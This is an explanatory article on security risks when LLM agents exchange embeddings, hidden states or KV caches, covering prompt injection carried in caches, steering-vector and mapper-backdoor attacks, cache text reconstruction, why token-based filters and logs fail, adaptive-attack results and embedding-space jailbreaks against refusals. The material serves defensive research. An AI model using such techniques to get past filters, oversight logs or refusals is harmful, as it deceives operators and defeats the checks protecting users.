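# Security risks when AI agents exchange activations and embeddings instead of text

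## What do agents send each other when they skip text, and who could tamper with it?

A multi-agent system divides a task among several language models, or several copies of one model, each with its own role and instructions. The agents usually cooperate by writing to each other in ordinary language, which software can scan in transit and people can read afterwards. Since 2023, researchers have also built systems in which agents instead send each other numbers from inside the model. These numbers form a latent message, and a handoff is when one agent passes a latent message to another. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of the field, compares eighteen such systems that had appeared by mid-July 2026.

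Suppose a company uses four agents to choose a supplier. A planner breaks the question down, one specialist reads the draft contracts, another reads the suppliers' web pages, and a coordinator recommends a supplier. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) tested a system with much the same layout. Each specialist in that system sends the coordinator a short visible statement of its conclusion and a far larger latent message that no person reads.

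### One token through a transformer

Qwen3-4B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, is a convenient example because several of the 2026 attack experiments use it. Its tokenizer first cuts the input text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary of 151,669 entries, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 2,560 numbers, in a table. The embeddings pass through 36 layers. Each layer outputs a new vector, called a hidden state or activation, for every token position.

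Positions exchange information through attention inside the layers. For each position, a layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of all positions so far, and the closer a key matches, the more of that position's value it adds to the current one. The keys and values of earlier positions do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. Prefill is the step that fills this cache from a prompt.

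After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state $h_t$ by an output matrix and turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, $p = \mathrm{softmax}(h_t W_{\mathrm{out}})$. It picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats.

A builder can copy the model's state at any of these stages. The copies differ a great deal in size:

| What the sender copies | Where it arises | Size per token in Qwen3-4B |
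|---|---|---|
| Token | At the output, after the model has picked one | About 17 bits |
| Embedding | Before the first layer | 2,560 numbers, about 5 kB |
| Hidden state | After any one layer | 2,560 numbers, about 5 kB |
| Keys and values | Inside all 36 layers | 73,728 numbers, about 147 kB |

The dimensions come from the model's configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and the sizes assume 16 bits per number. In Brito and Baquero's system, the specialists sent an average of 279 MB of cache per question, equivalent to roughly 1,900 tokens of text at this rate.

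Papers in this field often compare the 15 or so bits of a token with the 40,000 bits of a hidden state, as Liu does. The comparison is a little misleading because 40,000 bits is how much a hidden state could store, and one from an honest agent may not carry that much useful information. But an attacker can write whatever fits, so capacity is arguably the figure that matters when assessing attacks.

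When agents exchange text, only tokens pass between them, and the receiver has to rebuild everything else with its own weights. *KVMARK* (2026) describes the receiving agent tokenizing the message again and starting from its own input embeddings, so the sender's internal state is lost. Every latent channel removes the restriction to tokens, but how much the receiver still has to rebuild depends on where the message enters it.

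### Four kinds of channel

Builders want these channels because text is slow. The sender has to generate it one token at a time, and the receiver then has to process it again. Builders also hope to keep information that the sender loses when it picks a single token, and most of the systems below were more accurate than their text equivalents.

The smallest step away from text is to send vectors that the receiver takes as input embeddings. In *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023) had models debate this way, using a system they named CIPHER. At each step, the sender computes a probability $p_i$ for every token in the vocabulary. It then sends the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, $\sum_i p_i e_i$, instead of choosing one token. A model that finds "6" and "9" about equally likely sends a blend of the two. The receiver runs the blend through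 all its layers, as it would an ordinary token. A person can still get a rough reading by looking up the nearest token to each vector.

That rough reading is reliable only if the sender sends only genuine averages. The receiver's input layer doesn't enforce this. It accepts any vectors of the right length, including a soft prompt, which is a sequence of input vectors found by optimization that need not match any tokens.

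Other systems send hidden states. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system built for a pair of agents. The sender writes out a plan and collects its last-layer hidden state at each step. A small trained adapter rescales these vectors, which then enter the receiver between two marker tokens, where embeddings would normally go. All of the receiver's layers therefore process the message.

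Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, insert the message much deeper into the receiver. They pause the receiver partway through its layers and combine its hidden state at the last token with the sender's, by adding the two, averaging them or replacing the receiver's state with the sender's. Replacement worked best. They suspect this is because a summed vector is about twice the usual length and falls outside the range the receiver normally works in. For their reasoning benchmarks, they replaced the receiver's state after layer 26 with the sender's state after layer 26, which discards what the receiver had computed for that token up to that layer.

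In one of their tests, the sender read that a certain person was at a certain landmark, and the receiver, which had not seen this, had to name the country that person was in. With one vector replaced at one position, the receiver did almost as well as a single model that had read both prompts.

Passing a KV cache goes further, because the receiver does no computation of its own for the positions the cache covers. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, and most of the attack experiments on same-model handoffs build on it or use a similar system. All its agents are copies of one model. An agent reads the question and then runs for up to 80 steps without producing text. At each step, a fixed matrix converts the agent's last hidden state into something closer to an embedding, which becomes its next input. The agent then passes on the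 keys and values from every layer. The next agent puts them in front of its own cache and continues, and only the last agent writes text.

Zou and colleagues prove that, between copies of the same model, inheriting the sender's unaltered cache gives the same result as taking in the sender's output directly. In the four-agent chain of *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), each agent forwards the cache it inherited along with what it added, so anything an attacker inserts at the first handoff can reach every later agent.

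Copying a cache like this only works if the two models are the same. Between different models, a cache needs a mapper, a learned function that translates one model's KV cache into a form another model can use. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, built a simple one at NVIDIA. They ran 500 passages of web text through both models and recorded the caches. For each attention head in the receiving model, they then fitted a linear map from the sender's keys and values ($X$) to the receiver's own ($Y$) by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights:

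$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Each map draws on several of the sender's layers because the two models may have different numbers of layers. Before fitting the maps, Heo and colleagues remove the information about text position from each key so that the maps also work on prompts longer than those in the sample.

The translated cache is approximate. From the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 32-billion one, the map accounts for 79% of the variance in the receiver's keys and 65% of the variance in its values. The larger model still kept nearly all of its benchmark accuracy, but in two of the six model pairs the receiver kept less than half of its accuracy. Other mappers are trained neural networks. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), the network also merges the translated cache with the receiver's own, and *Latent Cache Flow* reduces the size of such a network from 956 MB to 13 MB.

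Zou and colleagues' proof of equivalence does not extend to mappers. With a mapper, the receiver works from a cache that, on ordinary web text, is close to the one it would have computed itself. Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent-in-the-Middle* that refusals and injection defences can be lost when the cache is translated.

Liu separates caches that agents send to collaborate from caches that engineers move only to save computation. The distinction is sensible for a survey of communication methods, but it makes little difference to an attacker, because in both cases the receiver continues computing from the numbers it gets.

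### How far the comparison with prompt injection goes

Two attacks on text systems, prompt injection and jailbreaking, are the natural comparison. A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party plants in content a model reads, meant to override the user's task. For example, a supplier might hide a line in its web page telling any AI system to recommend the supplier. A jailbreak is an input, usually from the user, that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse for safety reasons. In both attacks, untrusted data influences a computation that the user or developer should control.

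A hostile latent message fits this description too. The coordinator should obey the company that runs it, but a vector from somebody else influences what it recommends. The comparison is closest when the latent message began as text. If the specialist reads the supplier's web page and passes its cache to the coordinator, the cache carries the hidden instruction with it. Baser and colleagues tested this arrangement with a mapper in between. A person could still find the original sentence on the web page and recognize it as an attack.

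An attacker who can write vectors directly may not need a malicious sentence. Brito and Baquero replaced one specialist's latent reasoning with random values and, in a separate run, multiplied it by eight. Both changes brought Qwen3-4B's accuracy to nearly zero, and neither contained an instruction. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the system's internal states in normal runs with those in runs that a text attack had disrupted. From the difference they derived a steering vector, a direction in activation space that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its states. Adding this vector to clean runs reproduced much of the damage without any of the original attack text.

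Work unrelated to attacks offers a hint that a corrupted message can leave the receiver worse off than no message. To check that Interlat's receiver used its messages, Du and colleagues replaced them with random noise that had similar statistics. The smallest receiver, with half a billion parameters, completed 61% of its household tasks with real messages, 50% with no message, and 14% with one kind of noise. With the same noise, the two larger receivers lost far less, scoring a few points below their results with no message.

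Text attacks can be unreadable too. An attacker who can compute gradients can search for a string of tokens that looks like gibberish but works as a jailbreak. A filter can still scan that string because it is made of tokens. Adding noise to the vectors only ruins the answer. To make the coordinator recommend a particular supplier, an attacker has to know which vectors lead to that recommendation, and whether they can find out depends on what else they can access.

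### What the attacker can touch, and from where

Brito and Baquero sort attackers into three tiers by capability, and most of the other experiments of 2026 fit their scheme.

The text-only attacker supplies only words. In Brito and Baquero's version, this attacker controls what one specialist writes and can make it give false information about the contracts. Baser and colleagues consider a weaker attacker, an outsider who types a request or publishes a web page and knows nothing about the models behind the system.

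An attacker with write access can replace, rescale or otherwise alter the vectors before the coordinator uses them, but cannot compute gradients through the coordinator. Wang and colleagues list several places where an attacker could gain this access, including compromised inference servers, debugging tools that expose internal states, the middleware that stores and moves KV caches, and third-party handoff components. The attacker they study can also read saved states from earlier runs, which is how they obtain their steering vectors. Baser and colleagues describe a less obvious route, in which the attacker gets the company to adopt a specialist model of the attacker's choosing. That model computes the cache, so the attacker influences every vector without breaking into anything.

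The white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. Gradients show how to change each number in the message to make a chosen output more likely, so this attacker can search for a harmful vector while others have to guess. Brito and Baquero present their white-box results as an upper bound on what an attacker could do. That is fair, but real attackers may get closer to that bound here than in text systems. Liu points out that feeding one model's hidden states into another requires full access to both models, and that open-weight releases made such access routine. If the company built its agents from a public model, an attacker can download the same one.

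These tiers are not strictly ordered, because an attacker can have gradients without write access, or write access without gradients. Gradients help to find an attack, and write access widens the choice of what to send. Baser and colleagues also tested an attacker with white-box knowledge but text-only access, who computes gradients through the sender, the mapper and the receiver, then delivers the result as ordinary text at the end of a prompt.

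The attacker's position matters as much as the attacker's abilities. A compromised sender is a specialist that the attacker controls, so its latent message is hostile from the start. A tamperer on the path alters an honest specialist's message after it has been sent, for instance on a server that stores caches between steps. In both cases, the coordinator may see a plausible visible statement from the web-page specialist and a cache that does not match it. The remedies differ. If the specialist attaches a cryptographic seal to its cache, the coordinator can detect later changes, but this does not help against a compromised specialist, which will seal its own hostile cache.

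A mapper sits on the path and rewrites the message, so whoever supplies it could tamper with the message without having to intercept it. Baser and colleagues show that a mapper can contain a backdoor. Someone on the path could also read the message without changing it. A cache holds much of what the sender read, and the same researchers found that a translated cache leaks the prompt behind it. In the example, this could expose the terms of the draft contracts.

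The supplier with the doctored web page gets a hidden instruction to the coordinator without compromising the specialist or tampering with its cache in transit. The specialist works as intended when it reads the page, but the cache it sends carries the instruction as keys and values.

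## Which defences of text pipelines need tokens to work?

If the supplier-selection agents wrote to each other in text, the company would have several chances to stop the instruction hidden on the web page. It could filter the page before the specialist reads it, scan the specialist's summary on its way to the coordinator, and choose a coordinator trained to ignore instructions that arrive in summaries. It could also require a person to approve each order before the coordinator places it. Most of these defences need text as input, which a latent message does not provide.

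The table gives a verdict on each common defence when the specialist sends the coordinator a latent message, based on what the defence takes as input. "Still works" means only that the defence can run as before. A determined attacker may still beat it.

| Defence | What it examines | Verdict for a latent message |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vocabulary of the tokenizer | Every string the model reads | Nothing to read |
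| Removal of reserved role markers | Untrusted text | Only before the sender encodes the text |
| Perplexity filter | Tokens and their probabilities | Only before the sender encodes the text |
| Guard classifier on incoming content | Web pages, emails, files | Only before the sender encodes the text |
| Guard classifier on messages between agents | The messages | Nothing to read |
| Delimiters and spotlighting | Untrusted text inside a prompt | Only before the sender encodes the text |
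| Repeating the user's task after untrusted content | Nothing (it adds text) | Still works |
| Training to rank instructions by source | Role markers around tokens | Only before the sender encodes the text, in the model that reads it |
| Human review of messages between agents | Logs | Nothing to read |
| Redaction of outgoing messages | Names, prices, account numbers | Only before the sender encodes the text |
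| Limits on tools and data flow | Requested actions, origin of data | Still works |

### What the tokenizer prevents

The tokenizer makes attacks harder to find, although nobody designed it as a defence. Gradients point to small changes in a vector, but the changed vector rarely matches a token, so an attacker limited to text has to search among whole tokens. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) put the fastest gradient-based attacks on text at about one minute of GPU time per example. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found such attacks unreliable and recommended other methods. An attacker who can write vectors can instead follow the gradient directly.

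The tokenizer also helps keep the parts of a prompt separate. Chat models use reserved tokens to mark where the user's turn or a tool's output begins. If a web page contains the characters that spell one of these tokens, a well-written library encodes them as ordinary tokens or strips them. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that text in a web page can't escape the role the system gave it, although the text can still imitate a role marker in ordinary characters.

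A channel that carries input embeddings has no such guarantee, because the receiver accepts the embedding of a reserved token like any other vector. Imitation markers are a known problem even in text systems. *LocalAlign* (2026) proposes a training defence and includes fake delimiters made in embedding space among its test attacks. With a KV cache, the sender has already processed the role markers. The receiver gets keys and values for each position, but no record of which role each position had unless the sender also transmits the tokens.

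### Filters that look for suspicious text

A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity filter can reject the gibberish that gradient-based attacks tend to produce, because gibberish has high perplexity and ordinary prose has low perplexity. Calculating perplexity requires a probability for each input token. A language model assigns probabilities only to tokens in its vocabulary, so it has none for an arbitrary vector or an entry in a KV cache. Developers could build a statistical model of normal latent messages instead, but that would be a new detector with its own error rates.

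Guard classifiers are separate models that label text as safe or as an attack. Three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested are small language models, fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. They have their own tokenizers and weights, so a cache from Qwen3-4B isn't a valid input for them.

Another guard, PromptArmor, uses a language model to detect injections in text and then deletes them. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses PromptArmor as a comparison and notes that the deletion works only if the guard model quotes the injection verbatim. The guard model can't do this with a cache, which contains no words. Even if it could identify the positions that held the injection, deleting them would not be enough, because later positions have already taken in information from them through attention.

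### Filtering the web page before the specialist reads it

PromptArmor, applied to the supplier's web page, illustrates the verdict "only before the sender encodes the text". Suppose the company runs the guard on the page as soon as the specialist's browsing tool returns it, before prefill. If the guard finds and deletes the hidden line, the specialist computes its cache from the cleaned page, and the coordinator receives none of the instruction. If the guard ran between the specialist and the coordinator instead, it would have only the cache, which it can't read, and the visible statement, which may not match the cache.

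Filtering at the entrance is therefore worth doing, but it is the company's only chance to catch the hidden line. In a text pipeline, if the page filter misses the line, the specialist might still leave it out of its summary, and a second filter could check the summary. A specialist that passes on its full cache passes on the hidden line too. The filter also has to cover every source of text, including pages the specialist opens halfway through its task.

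All of this assumes that the message came from the text the company filtered. If an attacker controls the specialist or alters its cache on a server, the message can be malicious even when the web page is clean. Every "only before" entry in the table then becomes "nothing to read".

Delimiters have the same limitation. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text in the prompt, and tells the model which to obey. The company can add these markers to the specialist's prompt, but it can't insert them around the web page once the page is part of a cache. It can still mark the message as a whole, as Interlat does by placing hidden states between two marker tokens. Those tokens show the coordinator where the message begins and ends, but they don't separate the supplier's words from the specialist's conclusions.

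Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's task after the untrusted content, is easier to carry over because the coordinator can process a text reminder after any cache. Only experiments can show whether the reminder has as much influence after a cache as it does after text.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Other defences, unlike filters, change the model itself by training it to treat instructions differently depending on their source. Instruction-hierarchy training ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a tool's output. StruQ, as *LocalAlign* describes it, uses reserved tokens to separate trusted commands from untrusted data and trains the model to follow only the commands.

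SecAlign and its successor, Meta-SecAlign, keep this separation but train on pairs of answers. Chen and colleagues describe how to make a training example:

1. Take an ordinary instruction together with the data it applies to, such as a request to summarize a review.
2. Pick an unrelated instruction from the same dataset and insert it at the beginning or end of the data. This simulates an injection.
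3. Have the original, undefended model answer the clean version. This is the preferred answer, $y_w$.
4. Have the same model answer the inserted instruction on its own. This is the rejected answer, $y_l$.

Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the new model $\pi_\theta$ to minimize

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{undef}}(y_w \mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{undef}}(y_l \mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})}\right)$$

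$x_{\mathrm{inj}}$ is the prompt with the injection, $\pi_{\mathrm{undef}}$ is the undefended model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how close the new model stays to the undefended one. The loss falls as the new model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the undefended model does.

Meta-SecAlign trains a model to ignore instructions in untrusted data, using prompts that the model reads itself and that give the data a separate role. In a KV handoff, the specialist reads the web page and the coordinator does not, so the specialist has to represent the supplier's instruction as data. A company that hardens only its coordinator therefore hardens the wrong model. Baser and colleagues found that Meta-SecAlign loses much of its protection when another model has read the content.

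Something similar can happen in ordinary text systems. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-70B against delayed injections, in which the model reads a malicious instruction in one turn and a trigger in a later turn makes it act. Over 2,002 simulated episodes, the model's defensive training cut the success rate of immediate injections from 18.7% to zero. Delayed injections still succeeded in 11.8% of episodes, always at the later turn. Although the model had read every token itself, by then the instruction was in the conversation history, no longer in the channel marked as untrusted, and the user's new message was harmless.

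### Reviewing and redacting messages

People who investigate a bad recommendation usually start with the logs. In the example, they could read the web page that the specialist opened and the coordinator's final answer, but the log of the handoff between the two agents would be a very large file of numbers. They would therefore have trouble showing which agent went wrong.

Redaction removes sensitive details from what an agent sends. The company may want the contracts specialist to tell the coordinator which draft is cheaper without revealing the account numbers in it. In text, a program can search the outgoing message and blank out the numbers. With a latent message, the program has to remove them before the specialist reads the draft, which doesn't work if the specialist needs them for its own task. Editing only the visible text leaves the numbers in the cache.

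Anyone who obtains the cache may be able to recover the text. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) did this by running candidate tokens through their own copy of the model and finding the one whose keys or values matched the cache. On a sample of 1,000 real chatbot conversations, the best version of the attack recovered the text almost perfectly from a single layer's cache for five models. It needed the same weights and some calibration on known inputs. When the cache came from a fine-tuned model and the attacker had only the base model's weights, similarity to the original text ranged from 0.26 to 0.89 depending on the layer, where 1 is a perfect match. With a different model's weights, it stayed below 0.1. In *LCGuard*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied agents that share caches on purpose. In a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents, a trained decoder reconstructed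 private inputs with a success rate of 0.871, and a privacy method that constrains only the agents' outputs lowered this only to 0.845. LCGuard trains a transformation of the cache to defeat such a decoder while keeping the information the task needs. It reduced the success rate to 0.216, while the agents' helpfulness score fell from 0.780 to 0.710. Adding random noise instead reduced the success rate to 0.332, but helpfulness fell to 0.285.

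LCGuard is the closest equivalent to redaction for vectors, and it reduces helpfulness fairly little. But its leak rate of about one in five is much worse than that of text redaction, where deleting an account number removes it from the message.

A company that owns the model could also use reconstruction defensively, to recover what an honest specialist had read and fill some of the gap in its logs. But a cache that an attacker wrote directly may not match any text.

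### Limits on what agents may do

Limits on tools work without tokens because they apply to actions. Software outside the model can block every payment above a certain amount, whether a sentence or a vector led the coordinator to request it. Limits on data flow can also work without tokens because they depend on where data came from. The company's software can record that the coordinator has received something derived from an outside web page, and then block it from sending contract terms to an outside address.

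The record is less precise than it is with text, because the whole cache counts as untrusted if any of it came from the page. These limits also do little against the supplier in the example, who only wants a recommendation. Recommending a supplier is the coordinator's job, so there is no forbidden action to block.

### How well the text defences work

Comparisons with latent channels should not assume that text pipelines reliably stop attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which usually used a fixed list of known attacks. They instead used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence, tries many variants and learns from the results. They automated the search with other language models and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

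| Defence | Type | Attack success with adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Prompting | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Guard classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Guard classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Comparison of tool calls in two runs | 76%, or 95% for attackers who know its design |

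The rates are not comparable because the benchmarks and goals differ. For StruQ, for instance, the attacker only had to make the model print a fixed phrase. Attackers of the guard classifiers could see the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, while a supplier editing a web page would normally get much less feedback. But the human participants also had limited feedback, and together they succeeded in every scenario the organizers gave them.

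MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. Because it checks the agent's behaviour, it could in principle work on latent messages too. It did no better than the text-based defences, which were also weak. This suggests that a defence's strength doesn't depend mainly on whether it uses tokens.

*PISmith* (2026) confirms the result for Meta-SecAlign. It trained a language model to attack the 8-billion-parameter version, using only 100 training examples. Across thirteen benchmarks, the model's attacks succeeded on the first try 87% of the time, compared with 11% to 21% for existing search methods. When the model had ten tries, at least one succeeded virtually always.

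The defence has recently improved a great deal. Chen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, trace Meta-SecAlign's weakness to two causes. The first is its weak training attacks, which they replaced with injections that a second language model refines over 240 attempts per example. The second is the DPO loss above, which keeps the new model close to the undefended model's behaviour on prompts with an injection, where the undefended model does the wrong thing. Their loss, SecPO, replaces $\pi_{\mathrm{undef}}(y \mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})$ with $\pi_{\mathrm{undef}}(y \mid x_{\mathrm{clean}})$ for both answers, so the new model stays close to what the undefended model would have done without the injection.

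The comparison used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools, and counted a case as broken if any of 800 attempts worked. The attacks broke 81.3% of cases for the undefended Qwen3.6-27B and 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign, so the older training gave almost no protection here. With the new method they broke 8.8%, or seven cases, and the model performed about as well as before on ordinary tasks. The result is impressive, but it comes from the defence's developers, and published defences have a poor record once outsiders attack them.

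Text messages between agents are also easy to tamper with. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin et al., 2025) describes Agent-in-the-Middle, an attack in which someone intercepts the messages going to one agent and uses another language model to write instructions for that agent. The attacker knows the system's task but not which models it uses or how they are connected, and can't change anything except those messages. The attacker tries either to make the whole system refuse to work or to make it produce a particular wrong result, such as a program with an extra function that scans the user's files. On exam questions and programming tasks, the attack succeeded 40.7% to 99.3% of the time, depending on the goal, the task and how the agents were connected. Chains of agents were generally the most vulnerable.

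He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems that write software with a team of agents. The attack succeeded in 75.7% to 100% of cases against MetaGPT, a chain of agents with no monitoring step. Against ChatDev, it succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases through the chief technology officer and programmer agents, but never through the chief executive and chief product officer agents. He and colleagues attribute the failures to ChatDev's rules, which fix the goal and expected output of each phase. A text system can check whether a message has the expected content. For a latent message, the obvious equivalent is to check that the vectors have the right dimensions, but a hostile message can easily pass that check.

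The agents in these experiments ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to persuade. But even in a text system, someone who can rewrite messages in transit has a powerful way to mislead the coordinator.

### What there is to lose

How much protection a company loses depends on the text pipeline it would otherwise run. If that pipeline relies on a guard classifier and some delimiters, a determined attacker would probably have got through anyway. The company would mainly lose protection against careless and opportunistic attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider that protection a good reason to deploy detectors. The company could keep most of it by filtering web pages before the specialist reads them, as long as the specialist and the path to the coordinator are trustworthy.

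A company that could use a model trained with SecPO has more to lose by replacing text with latent messages. The reduction from 81.3% to 8.8% applies to a model that reads untrusted text itself, in a role reserved for such text. Chen and colleagues also exclude attackers with access to the weights from their main tests because, they argue, perplexity filters can easily catch the gibberish that gradient-based attacks produce. They do report some improvement against such attacks in an appendix. Relying on filters is reasonable for text but fails for latent messages, because the attacker can use gradients without producing any text for a filter to catch. The best available text defence therefore needs tokens both to keep the roles separate and to expose the attacks that its training may not stop.

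Without tokens, the defence most certain to be lost is probably the readable record of messages. The Agent-in-the-Middle attack succeeds against many text systems, but its instructions are written in words, so an investigator can later find them in the log, block the sender and add the message to the next round of training. After an attack through a latent message, the company might know only that the coordinator recommended the wrong supplier.

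## What can a vector make a model do that a sentence cannot?

The coordinator turns every token into an embedding, so an attacker who can write its input embeddings can make it do anything a sentence could. The added security risk depends on how much more the attacker can do with vectors that match no token.

### Searching among tokens and among vectors

A vocabulary $V$ allows $|V|^n$ different messages of $n$ tokens. With Qwen3-4B's 151,669 tokens, there are about $6 \times 10^{51}$ messages of ten tokens. Ten free vectors of $d = 2{,}560$ numbers each range over a continuous space of $n \times d = 25{,}600$ dimensions. The text messages are isolated points in that space, and text can't express anything between them.

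The difference matters most when an attacker searches for a message that produces a chosen reply $y$. A loss $\mathcal{L}(F(e), y)$ measures how unlikely that reply is under the model $F$, given the input vectors $e$. One backward pass gives the gradient of this loss with respect to all 25,600 numbers in $e$, so the attacker can adjust them all slightly to lower the loss, then repeat.

An attacker who can send only text has to swap whole tokens rather than adjust a vector in small steps. The new token's embedding may be too far from the old one for the gradient to predict the effect, so the attacker has to run the model to see whether each swap helped.

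Fort (2023) tried both vector and text searches in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*. The vector search normally ran for 300 steps. The text search tested every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 at each position, so replacing eight tokens took some 400,000 trials. More efficient text attacks use the gradient to shortlist candidates, but they still have to test the shortlist.

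Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt of limited length is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer. This means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They prove this by constructing a transformer for which finding the prompt amounts to solving a logic puzzle, so the result is little help in estimating how long an attack on a real chat model would take. Gradient descent on vectors isn't guaranteed to find the best message either, but in practice it tends to find one that is good enough.

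### How much one vector can carry

In Qwen3-4B, one embedding occupies $2{,}560 \times 16 = 40{,}960$ bits, compared with $\log_2 151{,}669 \approx 17.2$ for a token. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, turn this into an upper bound on the number of tokens $L$ that a model could generate from one vector of $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each:

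$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

For Qwen3-4B, a vector can store at most about 2,380 tokens, but a model can't use everything a vector can store. The last binary digits of each number barely affect the computation, and the model was trained to process token embeddings, not arbitrary vectors.

Kuratov and colleagues measured how much of a vector's storage capacity a model can use. They froze a model's weights, put one adjustable vector in front of a text, and optimized the vector until the model could predict the text from it. They repeated this with longer texts until accuracy fell below 99%. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, could reproduce 1,568 tokens of a novel from a single vector. Some of that comes from the model's ability to predict English, so they also tested random words, and the limit fell to 792 tokens.

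In this model, a vector removed between 4,500 and 4,900 bits of uncertainty about the text on average, whether the text was an old novel, recent fan fiction or random words. The limit therefore seems to depend much more on the model than on the text. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, a vector removed about 2,120 bits of uncertainty, or 6% of the 32,768 bits it could store.

Even so, 4,900 bits is about as much as 290 freely chosen tokens can carry. Capacity also grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 of them held 7,168 tokens in the smaller model. The accuracy figures are somewhat generous because the model saw the correct preceding text at each step, so one mistake couldn't lead to others. Kuratov and colleagues were studying compression and didn't test whether a model obeys instructions packed into a vector. An attacker may not need the model to obey instructions, since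 a vector that makes the coordinator reproduce a prepared recommendation would be enough.

Fort measured capacity from the attacker's side. The attack changed the embeddings of the first $a$ tokens in a random context and tried to make the model output a random sequence exactly. The longest sequence that it could force half the time was

$$t_{\max} = \kappa f \frac{a}{n}$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the numbers in each vector that the attacker controls, and $n$ is the number of contexts, each with its own target, in which the same change has to work. The constant $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate by fully controlling one vector. It ranged from 24 to 128 across eight models and was 105 for Pythia-2.8B, whose vectors are the same length as Qwen3-4B's.

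The two sets of measurements agree well where they overlap. Fort found that one vector could make Pythia-1.4B produce about 128 random tokens, and Kuratov and colleagues found a limit of 139 tokens for random words with the same model, although they used different criteria for success.

In practice, a message from another agent rarely comes immediately before the model's answer. For instance, LatentMAS places the inherited cache before the receiver's own prompt. Fort tested how the distance between a vector and the output affects the vector's control over the smallest Pythia model. Inserting up to 100 tokens of unrelated text made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, one vector still controlled about 8 output tokens, down from 24.

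On the same model, a text attacker needed about eight input tokens to force a single output token. Vectors gave about 200 times as much control per position. Text was more efficient per bit, needing about 8 bits of input for each bit of output, compared with 22 for vectors. Vector attacks are still stronger because the attacker has many more bits to work with. Fort concludes that turning input into tokens is, in a sense, a very powerful defence, and notes that systems that feed images to a language model as vectors lose this defence.

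These experiments used small models and mostly meaningless targets. They show how precisely a vector can control a model's output, but none of the models had safety training for the attacker to overcome.

### Attacks on refusals and on deleted knowledge

Embedding-space attacks on safety-trained chat models go back to Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*. Their attacker has downloaded an open model and wants it to answer harmful requests. The attack leaves the weights alone and optimizes input vectors so that the model's reply opens with agreement. It relies on a habit of chat models, which tend to carry on complying once they have started. In the version that Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, tested at more length, the goal is

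$$\min_{e_{\mathrm{adv}}} \mathcal{L}\big(F(e \,\|\, e_{\mathrm{adv}}),\, y\big)$$

where $e$ stands for the embeddings of the request, $e_{\mathrm{adv}}$ for the soft prompt appended to it, and $y$ for the agreeing opening. Nothing limits how far the soft prompt may stray from real embeddings.

In the 2023 experiments, the attack made Llama-2-7B's chat version begin its response by agreeing to every request in a standard set, after an average of 8.8 passes through the model. In the 2024 experiments, which covered four models, the lowest success rate was 99.4% when the attacker optimized a separate soft prompt for each request. GCG, the best-known text attack of the time, had reached 99% on one of these models, Vicuna, but only 56% on Llama 2.

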